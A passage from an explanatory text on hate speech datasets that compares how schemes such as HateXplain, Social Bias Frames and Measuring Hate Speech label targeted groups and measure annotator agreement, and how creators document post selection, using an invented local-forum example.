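| Not conceptualised | 2 | 3 |

For the seven datasets in the top right cell, the annotators' instructions often listed the groups, but the annotators only had to decide whether a post was hateful. Three datasets had labels for exactly the targets in their definitions. Two had labels for additional targets. One of these, for example, was meant for studying hate against immigrants, and a label for politicians was added after many posts turned out to be about them. The last three datasets were about abuse or toxicity in general.

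Yu and colleagues detected targets by searching the hateful posts in these datasets for words connected with eleven categories of target. In datasets with planned targets, a single unplanned category accounted for up to 16% of the hateful posts in which they detected a target. Unplanned targets can mislead a classifier. For example, if a dataset meant to cover hate against women also contains many attacks on left-wing politics, a classifier trained on it may flag political opinions.

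The three datasets with exactly matching targets also contained more posts about those targets, while groups that creators named only in a definition were often scarce or missing. Yu and colleagues speculate that labelling targets keeps creators and annotators aware of them. Another possible explanation is that creators who search for a group's name collect posts full of the words on Yu and colleagues' list. Three datasets are too few to decide between these explanations.

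The 15 datasets are a convenience sample, mostly taken from a collection that another team had already released, so the proportions may not hold for other datasets. The word list also matches words whether or not they are used to attack the group they are listed under. It includes "pig" under body image and "kid" under age, so it would count a post that calls a politician a pig as hate about body image. Yu and colleagues checked only 33 matches and did not measure how many targets the list missed, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 16%.

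### Why target labels are missing

Yu and colleagues speculate that some dataset creators don't label targets because doing so takes extra time and money. They also speculate that creators have little reason to record whom a post attacks because many competitions and benchmarks only require programs to decide whether it is hateful.

The available prices fit the first suggestion. Rahman and colleagues asked annotators to name the target and paid far more per judgement than Founta and colleagues, who didn't ask for targets. Annotators for *Measuring Hate Speech* received $7 for 26 comments, or about 27 cents each, and typically spent just under two minutes on each. But these prices don't isolate the cost of target labels, because Rahman and colleagues' annotators also marked hostile words, and those for *Measuring Hate Speech* also answered ten questions about how hateful each comment was.

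The extra annotation time depends mostly on how many posts need a target label. Suppose three annotators each read 20,000 posts and mark 5% of them as hateful. Naming the target of only those posts would add 3,000 answers to the 60,000 judgements, which would take about eight hours in total at ten seconds an answer. Naming the groups in every post would take 167 hours. Saving time is therefore a better reason for leaving target labels off harmless posts than off hateful ones.

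Dataset creators also report that some groups appear too rarely to support reliable labels. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) gave annotators a list of 16 groups to choose from for 20,148 posts. They kept a group only if at least two of the three annotators had chosen it in at least 100 posts. This left ten groups and excluded Buddhists, Christians, Hindus, men, heterosexual people and Indigenous people. They had also removed several categories of sexual orientation and gender identity because so few posts concerned them. Such a threshold prevents people from drawing conclusions from a handful of posts, but a team can apply it when analysing the data and still publish the rare labels, which users could then combine with labels from other datasets.

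Annotators may also disagree about whom a post attacks. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) notes that the target is often clear, but writers sometimes use vague or coded language that only some annotators understand. The Harlowbridge post "get rid of that lot at the mosque" probably attacks Muslims, but an annotator who knows that the thread is about asylum seekers might choose immigrants.

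### Broad categories or specific groups

A team that decides to label targets has several design choices to make. Take two invented posts from the Harlowbridge subreddit, one hostile and one supportive:

- "Muslim women are useless, get them out of this town."
- "Someone shouted at my neighbour for wearing a headscarf. Muslim women deserve better."

If annotators can choose only broad categories, they might label a post attacking Muslims as an attack on religion. Users of the dataset then cannot count attacks on Muslims separately from attacks on Jews or Christians. Specific labels are safer because users can merge them later, whereas splitting a broad label requires rereading the posts. However, specific labels give annotators a longer list to search and leave fewer posts for each group.

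Broad categories carry some information about how people express hate. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022) reports that a group's category, such as gender or race, appears to affect the wording of attacks more than the group's social power does. But many of the words associated with hate against a particular group relate to stereotypes about that group or to its history of oppression. A classifier whose "religion" examples are all antisemitic posts would therefore have little chance to learn the stereotypes in anti-Muslim posts.

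The borders between broad categories also vary by dataset. *Measuring Hate Speech* puts Muslims under religion, whereas *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) puts Muslims and Jews under culture and origin. The same posts could therefore produce different counts of religious hate. Even within one dataset, categories overlap. *Targeted Identity Group Prediction in Hate Speech Corpora* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports that race and national origin are one of the two most common pairs of targets in *Measuring Hate Speech*, presumably because an insult to Mexicans can fall under both.

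### One target or several

If annotators may choose only one target per post, they must choose between Muslims and women when a post attacks both. The dataset will then undercount attacks on the group they leave out.

Allowing several labels solves this problem, but the labels "Muslims" and "women" would then fit both a post that attacks Muslim women and a post that insults Muslims in one sentence and women in the next. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that *Measuring Hate Speech* cannot distinguish attacks on Black women from posts that attack a Black person and a woman separately. The difference matters for studying hate against people who belong to both groups, because a classifier might detect attacks on Muslims and attacks on women well but still miss attacks on Muslim women.

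A team can preserve the difference by adding combined groups to its list, letting annotators write the group's name, or making a separate record for each target in a post. Adding combined groups is practical only for a few combinations, since a list of 16 groups has 120 possible pairs.

### Attacked or only mentioned

Both Harlowbridge posts mention Muslim women, but only one attacks them. ElSherief, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) ran into this problem in *Hate Lingo* when they searched for tweets containing slurs. The same slur appeared in a violent threat and in a tweet criticising someone who thought they could use it and then apologise.

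Some instructions blur the distinction between attacking a group and mentioning it. The survey for *Measuring Hate Speech* asked whether a comment was "directed at or about" any groups, so its target labels apply to supportive comments as well as hateful ones. Users have to combine them with the hate ratings to find attacks. Mathew and colleagues sometimes describe the groups labelled in *HateXplain* as victims and sometimes as communities mentioned in the post. The two descriptions can give different labels even for a hateful post. For example, "Christians should drive the Muslims out" mentions both groups but attacks only Muslims.

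Instructions for language models can be equally broad. The prompt in *SPAR-Hate* (2026), which covers English and Chinese hate speech, defines the target as the "discussed or attacked entity". In one example, the correct target for a harmless question about ugly dogs is "dogs". This causes no problem if users also check the field that records whether the remark is harmful. The clearest solution is to ask which groups the post is about and, separately, which of those groups it attacks.

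Annotators also need a rule for posts that attack one person. If someone writes "you useless Muslim" to another user, the target identity is still Muslims, since the insult uses the person's religion. A separate field can record that the victim was an individual. ElSherief and colleagues distinguished hate directed at a person from hate against a whole group, and concluded that religion dominates the second kind, with 1,444 of 2,543 tweets. But their figures imply that at least 1,271 of those 1,444 tweets came from Waseem and Hovy's dataset, where one author wrote nearly all the racist tweets. The conclusion may therefore describe one person's habits more than those of Twitter users in general.

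### Hateful posts only or all posts

When a dataset labels targets only on hateful posts, researchers can count the attacks on each group and calculate a classifier's recall for each. But they can't use those labels to check whether the classifier wrongly flags harmless posts about Muslims, for example, because the dataset doesn't record which harmless posts are about Muslims.

Labelling targets only in hateful posts also makes datasets harder to combine. The Gab Hate Corpus, a collection of 27,665 posts from Gab, has target labels only for posts that annotators judged hateful. To use the corpus to test a program that identifies which groups a comment is about, Sachdeva and colleagues had to leave out every post without a target label, which left 7,801. They couldn't treat the unlabelled posts as being about no group, since some might still concern one.

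A team can save time by labelling the targets of all hateful posts but only a random sample of harmless ones. In the example with 20,000 posts, labelling 2,000 harmless posts would add 6,000 answers, or about 17 hours. If one in twenty of those posts concerned Muslims, the team would have about 100 harmless posts to check for false alarms about that group. For rarer groups, the team would have to search for posts that mention them and record that it had done so.

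### Separate or merged answers

Suppose all three annotators choose Muslims as the target of the hostile Harlowbridge post, but only the first also chooses women. Under a majority vote, the published label is only "Muslims" and omits the attack on women.

Majority voting regularly drops targets that annotators tend to overlook. If each of three annotators has a 30% chance of noticing an attack on women, at least two will notice it in only about 22% of such posts. *HateXplain* uses a two-out-of-three vote, which may explain why one post that combines an anti-Muslim slur with a sexist insult has Islam as its only target label.

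If a dataset keeps each annotator's answers separate, users can choose their own rule for combining them or keep the share of annotators who chose each group. Sachdeva and colleagues trained their program on these shares, so the hostile post would count as 1.0 for religion and 0.33 for gender, but they used majority votes to test it.

Disagreement about targets also differs from disagreement about how hateful a comment is. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) argues that annotators need not give a comment the same hate rating, because a strict annotator and a lenient one can both be consistent. Its statistical model estimates how strict each annotator is and adjusts the comment's score for this. The adjustment does not help when one annotator says a comment targets Muslims and another says it targets immigrants, because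 neither is being stricter.

Separate answers, together with target labels and information about the annotators, also let researchers ask whether people judge attacks on their own group differently. Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, selected 44,813 judgements of comments about people of colour from *Measuring Hate Speech*. They compared how the wording of comments related to hate scores for white annotators and for annotators of colour. The difference was small, explaining about 1.9% of the variation that the rest of their model left unexplained. It may not be a difference in judgement, because the score they used is assigned to the comment rather than to each annotator's judgement and already includes the correction for strictness. The result could therefore partly reflect which comments each group happened to read.

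### Four labelling schemes compared

*Social Bias Frames* contains 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites, each labelled by three annotators. Annotators first decide whether a post could offend anyone. Only those who answer yes or maybe then say whether it concerns a group or just an individual. For a group, they pick a name from a list or write one, then write out the stereotype that the post implies. This produced 1,414 different group names. Annotators can use free text to name a group such as "Muslim women" exactly, but someone has to merge different names for the same group before counting.

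In *HateXplain*, annotators choose targets from a fixed list of groups for every post, including harmless ones. For posts that most annotators find hateful or offensive, annotators also highlight the words that justify the label. They do not link the highlighted words to groups, so when a post has two targets, users of the dataset cannot tell which words attack which group.

In *Measuring Hate Speech*, annotators choose broad categories for every comment and then subgroups such as Muslims or transgender women. The dataset keeps each annotator's answers separate.

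*STATE ToxiCN*, a Chinese dataset published in 2025, ties each target to what the post says about it. According to Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, its 8,029 posts have 9,533 records, each with four fields:

1. the target, meaning the person, group or thing that the post comments on;
2. the argument, meaning what the post says about the target;
3. whether the comment is hateful;
4. the category of group it attacks.

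A post that insults Muslims and then women gets two records, while an attack on Muslim women gets one. In 854 records (9%), the comment attacks more than one category of group. The categories are broad. *System Report for CCL25-Eval Task 10* (2025) describes a Chinese competition with the same four fields. Its categories are region, race, gender, sexual minorities and "others", which includes religious groups. Comments that are not hateful get the category "non-hate".

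The two Harlowbridge posts would probably come out as follows, assuming that *STATE ToxiCN* has the same categories as the competition:

| Scheme | Hostile post | Supportive post |
|---|---|---|
| *Social Bias Frames* | Offensive; "Muslim women" from one annotator, "Muslims" from two; implied stereotype "are useless" | Not offensive; no target |
| *HateXplain* | Hateful; Islam | Normal; Islam |
| *Measuring Hate Speech* | High hate score; Muslims (3 of 3 annotators), women (1 of 3) | Low hate score; Muslims (3 of 3), women (1 of 3) |
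| *STATE ToxiCN* | Target "Muslim women"; argument "useless"; hateful; gender and others | Target "Muslim women"; argument "deserve better"; not hateful; non-hate |

A user looking for harmless posts about Muslims could find the supportive post through its target label in *HateXplain* and *Measuring Hate Speech*. In *STATE ToxiCN*, the user would have to search the wording of the target field, because the post's category is only "non-hate". *Social Bias Frames* has no target information for the post. A user counting attacks on Muslim women would find that combination preserved in *STATE ToxiCN* and in some of the answers in *Social Bias Frames*, but not in *HateXplain* or *Measuring Hate Speech*.

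### How well annotators agreed on targets

Researchers usually measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means that annotators always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more often than if they had answered at random in the same proportions.

| Scheme | Agreement on targets |
|---|---|
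| *Social Bias Frames* | Same group 80.2% of the time; alpha 0.50 |
| *HateXplain* | No separate figure; overall alpha 0.46 |
| *Measuring Hate Speech* | Alpha from 0.34 (age) to 0.80 (religion) |
| *STATE ToxiCN* | None in Park and colleagues' description |

These figures can't be used to rank the schemes, because annotators answered different questions about different posts. In *Social Bias Frames*, an alpha of 0.50 with 80.2% agreement implies that annotators would have agreed about 60% of the time by chance. It is also unclear which answers the 80.2% covers, because annotators agreed only 74% of the time on whether a post concerned a group at all, and two people who disagree about that cannot name the same group.

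The most detailed figures are for *Measuring Hate Speech*. Sachdeva and colleagues report an alpha for seven of its eight categories:

| Category | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Religion | 0.80 |
| Disability | 0.74 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.72 |
| Gender | 0.71 |
| Race | 0.67 |
| National origin | 0.57 |
| Age | 0.34 |

Before the researchers merged some answer options, alpha was below 0.5 on the ten questions about how hateful a comment was. Annotators agreed more about which group a comment concerned than about how hateful it was. However, the researchers had excluded annotators who missed the target in too many comments known to have one. This is a reasonable check on carelessness, but it probably also raised agreement by removing people who interpreted "target" more narrowly.

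Rarity can lower alpha even when annotators seldom disagree. In *Social Bias Frames*, annotators agreed 94% of the time on whether the post's author belonged to the group in question, yet alpha was only 0.17 because nearly all the answers were "no". Age was a rare target in *Measuring Hate Speech*, which may explain part of its low alpha. Disability was also rare but had an alpha of 0.74, so rarity cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps slurs against disabled people are easy to recognise, while words like "kid" and "old" often describe someone without making age the point of the comment.

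The agreement score of 0.46 for *HateXplain* appears to reflect mainly how consistently annotators chose between hateful, offensive and normal. Park and colleagues give 0.61 for the same dataset, but the figure *HateXplain* itself reports is safer to use. Neither figure measures how reliable the target labels are. Before counting attacks by group in *HateXplain* or *STATE ToxiCN*, a user could have two people label the targets of about 200 hateful posts without seeing the published labels, then compare their answers with each other and with the dataset. Choosing equal numbers of posts for each targeted group would prevent agreement on the most common targets from hiding disagreement about the rare ones.

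## Documenting how a dataset was collected

Dataset documentation is a written record of where a dataset's posts came from, how they were selected and labelled, who was involved and what the dataset is meant for. Only from this record can users learn which search words a team used, how many posts it discarded and when it downloaded them. Users who doubt the target labels can check them by reading some of the posts and labelling them again.

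### What creators leave out

Schmidt and Wiegand pointed out the problem in a 2017 survey of hate speech detection. As Vidgen and Derczynski summarise it, researchers often failed to report how they had sampled their posts, although readers need to know this to understand a dataset's biases. Later reviews counted how often various details are missing:

| Information | Datasets without it | Review |
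|---|---|---|
| Full description of the posts' authors | 59 of 63 (94%) | Vidgen and Derczynski |
| Explicit collection procedure | 322 of 492 (65%) | Yu and colleagues |
| Annotators' age, gender or other demographics | 78 of 135 (58%) | Wang and colleagues |
| Clear account of quality checks | 69 of 135 (51%) | Wang and colleagues |
| Any information about who the annotators were | 27 of 63 (43%) | Vidgen and Derczynski |
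| Annotators' instructions | 27 of 63 (43%), and only a brief summary for another 20 | Vidgen and Derczynski |
| Definition of hate speech | 23 of 135 (17%) | Wang and colleagues |

The 65% probably overstates how many creators don't say how they selected posts. Wang and colleagues could tell that 54% of the datasets they examined used keywords, which is more than the 35% for which Yu and colleagues found any explicit procedure. Yu and colleagues may have applied a stricter standard, and their review is broader. However, if creators name a method without giving details, for example by writing only that they searched Twitter for hateful terms, nobody can repeat the search or check the terms for confounds.

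The figure for post authors is partly unavoidable, because people who collect real posts seldom know who wrote them. In all four datasets with a full description of the writers, the posts were written for research, either by experts on hate speech or by schoolchildren playing assigned roles in a cyberbullying exercise. But dataset creators can count how many posts each account contributed without knowing who owns it, and that count would have revealed the most serious confound in Waseem and Hovy's data.

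Vidgen and Derczynski found detailed information about annotators for only 12 of 63 datasets, four of them in English, even though dataset creators know their annotators or could ask them. None of the creators systematically recorded whether annotators had experienced online abuse, which can affect how they judge a post.

In *From Languages to Geographies*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined whether dataset creators report where their posts and annotators come from. None of the 25 English datasets of real posts reported both origins. Four of the six Spanish datasets and seven of the eleven Arabic ones did, and in these the two matched at least partly. Creators of English datasets typically named only the platform and the website through which they hired annotators. One possible reason for the difference is that speakers of different Arabic dialects may not understand each other,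 so creators have to consider whether their annotators come from the same place as the posts. Researchers working in English may take American English for granted.

The origin of posts and of the people who label them matters because the same word can be hateful in one country and harmless in another. The Spanish verb "fregar", for example, can have a misogynistic undertone in Spain but not in Ecuador. Tonneau and colleagues also note that 48% of the people who labelled Founta and colleagues' English tweets were from Venezuela. They may have read English well but were less likely to know British or American slang.

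Because the datasets didn't document where tweets came from, Tonneau and colleagues inferred it from location tags and users' profiles. They could locate 50,116 English tweets, 8% of the posts in the English datasets they reviewed. Relative to their shares of the world's English speakers, the United States and the United Kingdom were heavily overrepresented, while India, Nigeria and Pakistan were underrepresented. The result is uncertain because users in some countries may be more willing to share their location. The datasets' creators could probably have located more of the tweets when they collected them, before so many became unavailable.

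### General documentation formats

Researchers have proposed several standard formats for documenting datasets. They differ in how much they ask about selection.

Bender and Friedman proposed data statements in 2018 for collections of text and speech. *Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research* (2022) lists seven parts of the long version:

- curation rationale;
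- language variety;
- speaker demographic, where "speaker" includes anyone who wrote a post;
- annotator demographic;
- speech situation;
- text characteristics;
- provenance appendix.

The explanation of how posts were selected belongs under "curation rationale." According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), dataset creators explain there the decisions and assumptions behind their choice of source and of any subset taken from it. They could do this without listing their search terms or giving any numbers.

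A data statement can also be complete but give little information. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), which reuses 200 of Davidson and colleagues' tweets, the entry on speakers reads "All speakers are Twitter users." *The ComMA Dataset V0.2* (2021), which describes a multilingual collection of social media comments, also reports that the writers could not be identified beyond their language. But it adds that many are probably from India or Bangladesh, given the topics, and that there is no data to confirm this. This entry is more useful because readers can tell what is known from what is guessed.

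*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) has a longer list of questions for datasets of any kind. Creators describe how they acquired the data, who collected it and what they were paid, and whether the people in the data knew and consented. If the dataset is a sample from a larger set, creators state the sampling strategy, and one example answer is "probabilistic with specific sampling probabilities". No other general format comes as close to requesting inclusion probabilities. Creators are supposed to read the questions before collecting any data and answer them afterwards.

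Dataset cards are the information pages for datasets on Hugging Face. The site's template has five sections with 17 subsections. Creators describe the collection process under "Source Data" and their reasons for making the dataset under "Curation Rationale". Other subsections cover annotators, personal information, biases and limitations.

Croissant is a standard, machine-readable format for describing a dataset and its structure, so that software can find the dataset, load it and identify its fields. Additional Responsible AI metadata covers how the dataset was created, its limitations and its intended use.

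All these formats are meant for many kinds of data, so creators of a hate speech dataset have to decide for themselves whether to include a list of search words or the number of posts per author.

### How completely people fill them in

*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) covers all 24,065 datasets that were on Hugging Face in March 2023. Only 7,433 (31%) had a non-empty dataset card. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% had content in all five sections of the card template, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads.

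Even for popular datasets, most of the text on dataset cards covered topics other than selection and its effects. On the top 100 cards, descriptions of the dataset and its structure made up 70% of the text, while considerations for use, which include biases and limitations, made up 2.1%.

The 86% also reflects a low standard, since Yang and colleagues used a program that looked for the section headings and checked whether there was anything under them. A section on dataset creation could apparently count as complete even if it mentioned only personal information. For *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023), researchers read and coded 321 cards. They found full or partial information on dataset creation in only 17% and on considerations for use in 9%. Only 18% of the cards identified the people who produced the source data.

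Conferences can make documentation a condition of publication. In 2025, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, told authors in its datasets track to submit a Croissant file with their paper. In a later review, NeurIPS reported that most accepted papers had one, although some initial submissions lacked details such as the licence.

But a dataset's creators may have written little or none of the file themselves. Hugging Face and several other hosting sites generate it automatically, and a program can list a dataset's columns without any information about how the creators selected its rows. A team could therefore meet the 2025 requirement without recording its search words.

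NeurIPS (2026) announced in May that every dataset submitted to the track must also have Responsible AI metadata. According to NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online form for adding this metadata, choices of scope, collection method and context restrict where people can safely use a dataset. Creators must describe those limits, including tasks the dataset was not designed for.

This is an improvement, because a program cannot work out the answers from the files. How specific the answers are will depend on how closely reviewers read them. The rule also applies to only one track of one conference, and many hate speech datasets first appear elsewhere, for example at workshops on abusive language.

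### The cards of two well-known datasets

The card for *Hate Speech and Offensive Language*, Davidson and colleagues' data, is a largely unfilled template. Its heading is still "Dataset Card for [Dataset Name]". The licence is "unknown" in one place and "MIT License" in another, and the sample record has different field names from the data. The entry on personal information does include the important fact that usernames have not been anonymised.

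Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* has much more detail about labels and annotators but no more about selection:

| Information | *Hate Speech and Offensive Language* | *Measuring Hate Speech* |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Twitter | "Social media", with no platform named |
| Dates of posts | None | None |
| How posts were selected | "More Information Needed" | None |
| Definition of hate speech | None | None, but scores above 0.5 are "approximately hate speech" |
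| Target groups | None | Eight categories and 42 subgroups |
| Annotators | Votes for each tweet, but nothing about who cast them | 7,912 people and six demographic characteristics |
| Biases and limitations | "More Information Needed" | Only differences in annotators' strictness |

The second card, for *Measuring Hate Speech*, is marked as a work in progress. As of January 2025, its edit history showed no changes since November 2022.

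Both cards link to papers that contain some of the missing information. For example, Davidson and colleagues' paper explains how they selected the tweets. Anyone could add this explanation to the card in a few minutes. Without it, a user who downloads the data but doesn't read the paper won't learn that every tweet contains a listed term.

According to the first card, a volunteer added the dataset to the site, so Davidson and colleagues may never have seen the template and may not be to blame for the blank entries. The same 24,783 tweets also appear under Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for HateOffensive*, with different field names. Correcting one card would not help users of the other copy.

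### A record for hate speech datasets

Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, lists seven decisions that creators should make deliberately and then reveal:

1. the definition of hate;
2. the source of the posts;
3. the labels and how they are structured;
4. the annotators' instructions;
5. the labelling process;
6. the choice of annotators;
7. the rule for combining their answers.

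The list covers labelling thoroughly but covers post selection only under "source". Documentation of a hate speech dataset needs more detail about selection, because the search words, the subreddits and the limit on posts per author can each create or prevent a confound.

Suppose the Harlowbridge team makes a second dataset, this time from posts written in April 2025. Its record might look like this:

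| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Training a classifier and estimating the prevalence of hate in five local subreddits. Not suitable for estimates about other towns or all of Reddit. |
| Population | All English posts and comments in the five subreddits, 1 to 30 April 2025 |
| Download | 420,000 posts on 10 May 2025 |
| Discarded before selection | 15,000 posts whose text users or moderators had deleted; 5,000 duplicates and automated posts. 400,000 left. |
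| Search words | asylum, foreigner, gay, immigrant, Jew, lesbian, migrant, mosque, Muslim, refugee, trans, woman. Whole words, singular and plural, in capitals or lower case. No misspellings. |
| Search results | 10,000 posts with a listed word, 390,000 without |
| Limit per author | 20 posts with a listed word, picked at random. This excluded 2,000 posts and left 8,000. |
| Posts labelled | 2,000 of the 8,000 with a listed word and 1,000 of the 390,000 without, both drawn at random |
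| Inclusion probability | With a listed word: 1 in 4, or less for authors over the limit. Without: 1 in 390. |
| Definition | Hate speech attacks people for their race, religion, national origin, gender, sexual orientation, disability or age. Other insults are offensive. |
| Instructions | Published in full. Annotators apply the written rules, not their own definition. |
| Targets | For all 3,000 posts, annotators name every group the post is about and then mark the groups it attacks. They may write in combined groups such as "Muslim women". |
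| Annotators | Six UK residents aged 22 to 61, four women and two men, two of them Muslim. Three annotators per post, after two hours of training. |
| Combining answers | All individual answers published, along with a majority label |
| Later removals | Eight posts, at their authors' request. Version 1.1 has 2,992 posts. |
| Known gaps | Images, misspelt search words, and posts deleted before 10 May |

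A second table covers the subreddits:

| Subreddit | Why the team chose it | Posts left after cleaning | Posts with deleted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harlowbridge | Largest local forum | 210,000 | 9,000 |
| HarlowbridgeNews | Arguments about local politics | 70,000 | 3,000 |
| HarlowbridgeParents | Many women among its members | 50,000 | 1,900 |
| HarlowbridgeFC | Football talk, so that the topic does not become a sign of sexism | 40,000 | 1,000 |
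| HarlowbridgeUncensored | Founded by people banned from the main forum; the team expected more hate | 30,000 | 100 |

Knowing why a forum was chosen helps users decide what to check. HarlowbridgeUncensored was chosen because it contained hate speech, so a classifier might learn the forum's slang. Its moderators and users deleted only about 0.3% of its posts, compared with about 4% in the main forum. If its posts in the dataset have a higher rate of hate speech, some of the difference may come from moderation.

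The download date matters for the same reason. Moderators had between 10 and 39 days to remove a post before the team copied it. A team that collected posts within minutes after they appeared would find more of the worst ones.

A record needs numbers, such as the limit on posts per author, so that users can weight the posts correctly. Suppose one person wrote 100 posts with a listed word. The limit keeps 20 of them at random, and each of those has a 1 in 4 chance of being drawn. On average, five of this person's posts enter the dataset, and each should have a weight of 20 to represent all 100. A user who didn't know about the limit would give each a weight of 4, so the five posts would represent only 20. If most of this person's posts were hateful, the estimated prevalence of hate speech would be too low.

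In addition to the general record, the team should store each post with its subreddit, date, matching search words, inclusion probability and a random code for its author. Users can then split the data by author or subreddit and calculate weighted scores without repeating the team's work.

The program that selects the posts can produce much of this record if the team has it print a count after every step. The reasons for choosing each subreddit are harder to recover later, so the team should write them down when it chooses.

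*MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020) adapts datasheets for use by experts describing translation datasets that other people made. It leaves out several questions about who collected the data and when, and all the questions about cleaning and labelling, because outsiders would be unlikely to know the answers.

### Shared definitions or a stated standpoint

Researchers disagree about how much dataset creators should standardise the decisions they document. Poletto and colleagues, who reviewed 64 datasets in 2021, favour common benchmarks and shared frameworks for defining and labelling hate. If every team used the same categories, users could merge datasets and compare scores more reliably.

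Wang and colleagues argue against this, drawing on the sociologist Max Weber's notion of an ideal type, a simplified concept that an observer constructs to make sense of something complicated. Such a concept necessarily emphasises some features and neglects others. A team that thinks of hate mainly as slurs, for instance, may overlook antisemitic conspiracy theories, which often rely on coded language. Wang and colleagues therefore want each team to choose a definition that suits its purpose and to document its perspective, assumptions and value judgements. Yu and colleagues likewise suggest positionality statements, in which researchers describe how their background and views may have influenced their work.

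Wang and colleagues are probably right that one definition will not suit everyone, since platforms and researchers define hate for different purposes. Even a common definition might not make labels comparable. Vidgen and Derczynski point out that two teams can apply the same labelling framework so differently that their datasets remain incompatible.

But this argument concerns what counts as hate. It gives teams no reason to differ in how they report the number of posts they discarded. Whatever a team believes about hate, it searched for certain words on certain dates, and a standard form makes these facts easier to find and compare. Yu and colleagues call for both standardised reporting and positionality statements, and the two complement each other.

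A statement of standpoint is most useful when it explains a particular decision. For example, "We left out attacks on political parties because we wanted to study prejudice against minorities" lets readers know which posts are excluded and check the claim against the data. If the statement is only "We are computer scientists from Europe", readers have to guess what difference that made.

Whether annotators were supposed to follow rules or give their own opinion is part of the standpoint, but it deserves its own entry. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* calls these approaches prescriptive and descriptive. Bhandari explains that a prescriptive team gives detailed rules and wants everyone to apply them the same way, while a descriptive team might ask, "In your opinion, do you consider this text hateful?"

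To interpret disagreement between annotators, users need to know whether the annotators were asked to apply set rules (the prescriptive approach) or give their own opinions (the descriptive approach). If two of three Harlowbridge annotators call a post hateful under the prescriptive approach, someone has probably misapplied the rules, or the rules are unclear. Under the descriptive approach, the split shows that their opinions differ, and a majority vote would discard that information.

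### Objections to detailed documentation

Documentation takes a modest amount of time compared with the rest of the work, though many researchers would say it is time spent for little credit. At thirty seconds a judgement, labelling the 3,000 Harlowbridge posts three times takes 75 hours, whereas writing the record might take a day if the team saves its counts along the way.

It is harder to show that documenting a dataset earns its creators credit. Yang and colleagues found that the 31% of datasets with a non-empty card received 95% of all downloads. Documentation could attract users, but people may also be more willing to write cards for datasets that are already popular. Just 82 datasets account for 80% of all downloads, so a few famous ones could produce most of the pattern.

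Documentation has sometimes made further research possible. Vidgen and Derczynski mention that Binns and colleagues used the detailed metadata published with a set of Wikipedia comments to study how annotators' demographics affected their labels.

A more serious objection is that detailed documentation can identify people. Anyone who has the exact text of a public post may be able to find its author with a search engine. Even a target label can identify someone if, for example, a town's forum has only one openly transgender member. The six Harlowbridge annotators are at risk too, since local readers might recognise the one described as a 61-year-old Muslim man.

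Most of the record can be public without this risk, because search words, counts and inclusion probabilities describe the procedure rather than individuals. The team can give annotators' ages in broad bands and report each characteristic separately. It can also combine target groups that are too small to publish safely, as long as it says so.

Sensitive details about individual posts may need restricted access. Tonneau and colleagues recommend publishing an anonymised dataset and giving researchers the full version on request, under conditions that protect users. The creators then have to spend time answering requests, possibly for years.

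Vidgen and Derczynski suggest that a data trust, an institution that stores many datasets and approves users, could take over this work. They describe a related case, the website Jihadology, which collected extremist propaganda for researchers. After British officials tried to shut it down in 2019, it moved sensitive material to a secure area for approved users. But few dataset creators could afford a custom-built solution like that.

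Search lists also go out of date. People invent new slurs, hashtags disappear and the groups under attack change, so a list from 2016 would be a poor way to find hate today. This is a good reason not to reuse an old list uncritically, but it also makes recording the list more valuable, because later readers may not recognise what the posts refer to. Someone who sees "MKR", the abbreviation for a cooking programme, in Waseem and Hovy's list can work out why a classifier trained on their tweets associates the programme with sexism.

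An old word list also helps a team measure change. If the Harlowbridge team searched for its twelve words again in 2027, it could compare the results with those for 2025. It could then search separately for newer words to see how much hate the old list had begun to miss.

Documenting a dataset does not improve the data. If one person wrote nearly all the racist tweets in a dataset, a classifier trained on it will still do badly on racism by other people, even if the documentation reports the problem. Vidgen and Derczynski therefore go too far when they write that a dataset's bias is "only problematic when the biases are unknown or hidden".

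Documentation can change how people use a dataset and, if it starts early enough, how a team collects it. A user who knows about the one prolific author can choose another dataset for work on racism. A team that has to record a limit on posts per author before collecting data will at least have to consider setting one. There is little evidence on how often documentation has these effects. The studies of dataset cards measured whether people filled them in, not whether their datasets were better.

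### Whether openness invites criticism

Waseem and Hovy published their 17 search terms and the ID of every tweet. Other researchers could use the IDs to look up who had written any tweet that was still online. This unusual openness allowed Wiegand and colleagues to identify the few prolific authors and test the effect of removing the search terms, which made their criticism specific.

Many other datasets cannot be examined in the same way. Without author information for HatEval, for example, outsiders cannot tell whether a few people wrote most of its hateful tweets. Someone who searches the literature for known faults will find many in Waseem and Hovy's data and could easily conclude that a less documented dataset is safer, even though it may have worse faults that outsiders cannot detect.

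Dataset creators have a reason to document less, because critics can use what they disclose. A team that reports how many people wrote the posts in its dataset may see that number quoted against it for years, a risk it could have avoided by never counting. The most useful details are the most exposed to criticism because they are specific, whereas a vague statement like "we searched for hateful terms" gives critics little to test.

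Creators who are open about how they collected a dataset may suffer less for it than they fear. At the end of 2020, more than a year after Wiegand and colleagues criticized Waseem and Hovy's dataset, Vidgen and Derczynski's review still listed it as one of three that dominated the field. Researchers may have kept using it partly out of habit, but the criticism had clearly not driven them away.

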